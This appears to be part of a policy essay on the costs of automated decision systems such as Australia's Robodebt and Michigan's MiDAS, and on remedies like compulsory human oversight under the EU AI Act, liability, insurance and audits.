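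Robodebt failed even as a way to save money. The government expected the package of measures that included it to save A$1.7 billion over five years. The Royal Commission estimated that the scheme saved A$406 million and cost A$971 million to run, suspend and wind back, according to the transcript of *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*. The department had to bring in many temporary staff to answer enquiries. Its staff had also probably already recovered most of the money by investigating the worst mismatches each year, so the cases left to automate were worth less.

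Moving the cost back to the government took about a decade. The Mandarin's *Robodebt failures ‘should have been obvious’ to senior public servants, judge finds* reported a federal judge's finding that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, an average of nearly A$2,000 each. The government refunded the money and cancelled the remaining debts. It distributed about A$112 million in compensation in 2022, and in June 2026 the Federal Court approved another A$475 million, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. People who chose an individual assessment will not be paid until at least mid-2028.

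The compensation alone is more than the scheme's estimated savings. Adding the A$475 million to the Royal Commission's figures brings the government's net loss to more than A$1 billion.

### What Michigan found when it checked

Michigan launched MiDAS in October 2013 to process unemployment claims and detect fraud. If the software flagged a claim and the claimant didn't return a questionnaire, it recorded a finding of fraud, according to the court ruling in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute* (FindLaw). The finding became final if the claimant didn't protest within 30 days. The state stopped making these decisions automatically in August 2015 and later re-examined them, with results published in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

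| Who made the original finding | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The computer, followed by an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The better figure for the error rate is 85%. The 93% often given in news reports came from an earlier review of only some of the cases, as Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) makes clear. Most of the people in the reversed cases had received money they weren't entitled to but had not intended to cheat, so the computer had often found a real overpayment and wrongly labeled it fraud.

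Investigators seem to have helped, although the two groups may have contained different kinds of cases. But a 44% reversal rate is still terrible. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), published partway through the review of cases that involved staff, reported that 72% of the reversals came from averaging wages over a quarter, much as Robodebt averaged them over a year. An investigator who relied on the same averages would have repeated the computer's mistake.

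The agency had resolved 4,955 fraud cases through appeals, and nobody had appealed the 62,784 in the table. So only about 7% of the findings had gone to appeal, although about 70% of the rest turned out to be wrong. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that some claimants lost homes or went bankrupt.

Michigan refunded more than $20.8 million to nearly 40,000 people, according to the State of Michigan's *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (2019). About 3,000 people also shared a $20 million settlement, which a court approved in January 2024.

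Checking the computer's findings would have cost much less than the settlement. In 2012, the agency expected to save about $35 million a year by laying off 432 people, Michigan Public (2012) reported, or about $81,000 a job. The state attributed those layoffs to lower federal funding, not to new software, but the figure is a rough guide to the cost of staff time. A two-hour review of each of the 40,195 cases that the computer decided alone would have cost about $3.6 million, less than a fifth of the settlement. The money would have been well spent only if the staff had looked for evidence of intent and used people's actual weekly wages.

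### Requiring a person to oversee the system

The most direct remedy is to make human oversight compulsory. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, override the system's output and stop it. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A deployer that doesn't can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for smaller firms, whichever is lower).

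The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date for most of these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and public benefits, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Many deployments fall outside the rules. The Act counts credit scoring as high-risk but makes an exception for detecting financial fraud, so the rules probably wouldn't apply to the bank's agent. They would apply to an AI system that decides whether to reclaim welfare benefits. But the Act's definition of AI isn't meant to include software that only follows rules written by people, so systems like Robodebt and MiDAS might not be covered either.

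Article 14 also sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch. Suppose the bank had to employ a reviewer and chose a hurried one, who costs $0.50 a case and catches 5% of errors. Customers would lose an average of $8.79 a case, compared with $9.25 without review and $1.85 with good review.

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, thinks rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't do the checking the policies require. The rules then legitimise systems that nobody effectively checks, because officials can point to the person overseeing them. Green would make an agency justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public would then have a say in whether the agency goes ahead.

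The Michigan figures support much of Green's argument, since investigators let through thousands of bad findings. The figures also suggest that flawed oversight can be better than none. Green's proposal addresses both points, because an agency required to test its investigators first would have learned how many errors they missed.

Compulsory oversight can also protect the deployer from blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator may take the blame for a failure despite having had little control, which protects the technology and the company behind it. After Uber's self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable but charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was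 partly at fault, but Uber had removed the second operator and rarely checked the videos of its operators.

Article 14 therefore makes it more expensive for a firm to have no reviewer, at least for the systems it covers. A firm with a bad reviewer faces higher costs only if regulators measure what reviewers catch, for example by planting errors. Without such tests, a firm could comply by writing a job description and a training manual.

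### Making the deployer pay

Liability changes the bank's calculation by making every missed error more expensive. Few laws deal specifically with harm caused by AI agents, so people usually have to rely on ordinary rules about negligence, contracts or defective products, as Moffatt did.

The EU has made it easier to sue over faulty software. Under a revised directive on product liability, member states must treat software, including AI, as a product if it goes on sale after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses, such as a missed rent payment. It applies mainly to manufacturers, not deployers. In 2025, the Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to prove fault for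 harm caused by AI.

Agents make it harder to work out whom to sue. One company may have trained the model, another may have built the agent, and a bank may have given it access to customers' accounts. A customer whose account the agent froze deals only with the bank and cannot tell whether the model or the bank's instructions were at fault. The Air Canada approach is simpler for customers because it holds the deployer responsible for what its system tells them. The deployer can then try to recover any compensation from its suppliers.

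Even a clear right to compensation does little if people don't use it. About 7% of Michigan's fraud findings went to appeal. If the same share of the bank's customers claimed their full loss, each missed error would cost the bank about $280 on average. Review would then be worth $1.09 a case to the bank, less than the $2 it costs.

Liability is an even weaker incentive when the firm pays years later. A firm that discounts future costs by 10% a year would treat a payment of $1,850 in ten years as about $713 today. Half of the bank's customers, instead of one in five, would then have to claim before review paid for itself.

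Courts could make up for customers who never file a claim by awarding those who do more than they lost. At a claim rate of 7%, the bank would keep its reviewer if each customer who won a claim received about $5,100. But if everyone then claimed, the bank would be willing to pay up to $21 to review a case, although the review prevents only about $8 of harm. Class actions avoid this problem because they compensate more people rather than increasing the amount each person gets.

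Robodebt shows how a deployer can lose individual cases without changing its behaviour. Members of Australia's administrative appeals tribunal ruled several times that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department corrected those people's debts but kept using averaging for everyone else. The lowest level of the tribunal didn't publish its decisions, so other recipients couldn't easily learn about them. The government stopped relying on averaging only in 2019, when it faced Federal Court cases that could have settled the question for everyone.

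Officials are also hard to hold personally responsible. In the MiDAS litigation, a US appeals court ruled for two supervisors without deciding whether the system's questionnaires and notices were unconstitutional. The four remaining claimants had received notices and a chance to appeal before the state took any money, and no earlier case had clearly established that this was inadequate. Taxpayers fund any compensation a government pays, so the threat of paying it probably influences officials less than it would a firm's managers.

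Liability raises the cost of skipping review more than the other remedies do, provided that the people harmed can bring claims together and soon after the harm.

### What insurers will cover

Insurance can raise or lower the cost of skipping review. If the bank is liable for its customers' losses but buys cover at a fixed premium, it has no more reason to keep a reviewer than before. Good review would reduce its expected claims by $7.40 a case, so an insurer could offer a discount of up to that amount to a bank that proved its reviewers were effective. Any discount above $1.43 a case would persuade the bank to keep them.

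Some insurers want to avoid covering losses caused by AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policies for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several large insurers, including WR Berkley, had asked US regulators for permission to exclude claims involving AI. An exclusion leaves the deployer to pay for its own mistakes, which gives it a stronger reason to check its AI's work. But if the deployer is too small to pay, its victims bear the loss.

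Others have begun to sell special cover for AI. In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, founded to insure AI agents, requires the firms it covers to pass an audit against its own standard. This requirement is closer to the discount for good review, as long as the audit measures how many errors reach the firms' customers. If auditors checked only whether a firm has an oversight policy, the audit would add paperwork and the insurer would still have to guess at the risk.

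Insurers can't charge for harm that nobody can claim for. As long as the bank's customers have no realistic way to recover their $1,850, an accurate premium would not include it.

### Who has to report, and to whom

Most of the new US state laws on AI incidents apply to developers. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious safety incidents within 15 days, and New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours from January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois will also require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026). These laws concern dangers such as a model that helps someone build a weapon. A bank that wrongly froze 500 accounts would have nothing to report under them, so they don't change what a company loses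 by skipping review.

Other laws do apply to deployers. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that discriminate and required them to tell workers when they use it for decisions such as hiring. The notice is mainly paperwork, but the ban exposes employers to lawsuits. From January 2027, California's privacy rules will go further by requiring businesses that use automated technology for important decisions, such as hiring, to notify people and often let them opt out. A business is exempt from these duties if a person who understands the output reviews it and has the authority to change the decision. This makes skipping review more expensive, although inspectors will again have to distinguish real reviewers from nominal ones.

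Compulsory audits can be easy to evade. New York City requires employers to publish annual bias audits of automated hiring tools. *Null Compliance* (2024) checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. Some of the others may not have used such tools, but outsiders couldn't tell which, because the law gives employers so much discretion to decide whether it applies to them.

A weak audit can legitimise a system as much as a weak reviewer can. Australia's Ombudsman investigated Robodebt early in 2017 and reported that the scheme calculated debts accurately from the available information. The department had contributed heavily to the report, and ministers cited it for years as proof that the scheme was lawful. Stronger criticism was easier to ignore. The government hired the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers to help fix the scheme but never took delivery of its critical report.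 In 2018, solicitors drafted advice that income averaging was not permissible, but nobody had the advice finalised or acted on it.

The Royal Commission recommended that Australia consider giving a public body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions, and making the rules behind them available to independent experts. Such a body wouldn't need to check many cases. If Michigan had re-examined a random 100 of the computer's fraud findings at the start, it would probably have reversed between 78 and 92 of them. The review would have cost about $9,000, at two hours a case.

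But an audit has to have consequences. Australia's welfare department compared averaged debts with hand-calculated ones before Robodebt began, and it went ahead anyway. If the department had been required to publish the 95% figure, or to stop until the figure improved, it would have found it much harder to continue without review.
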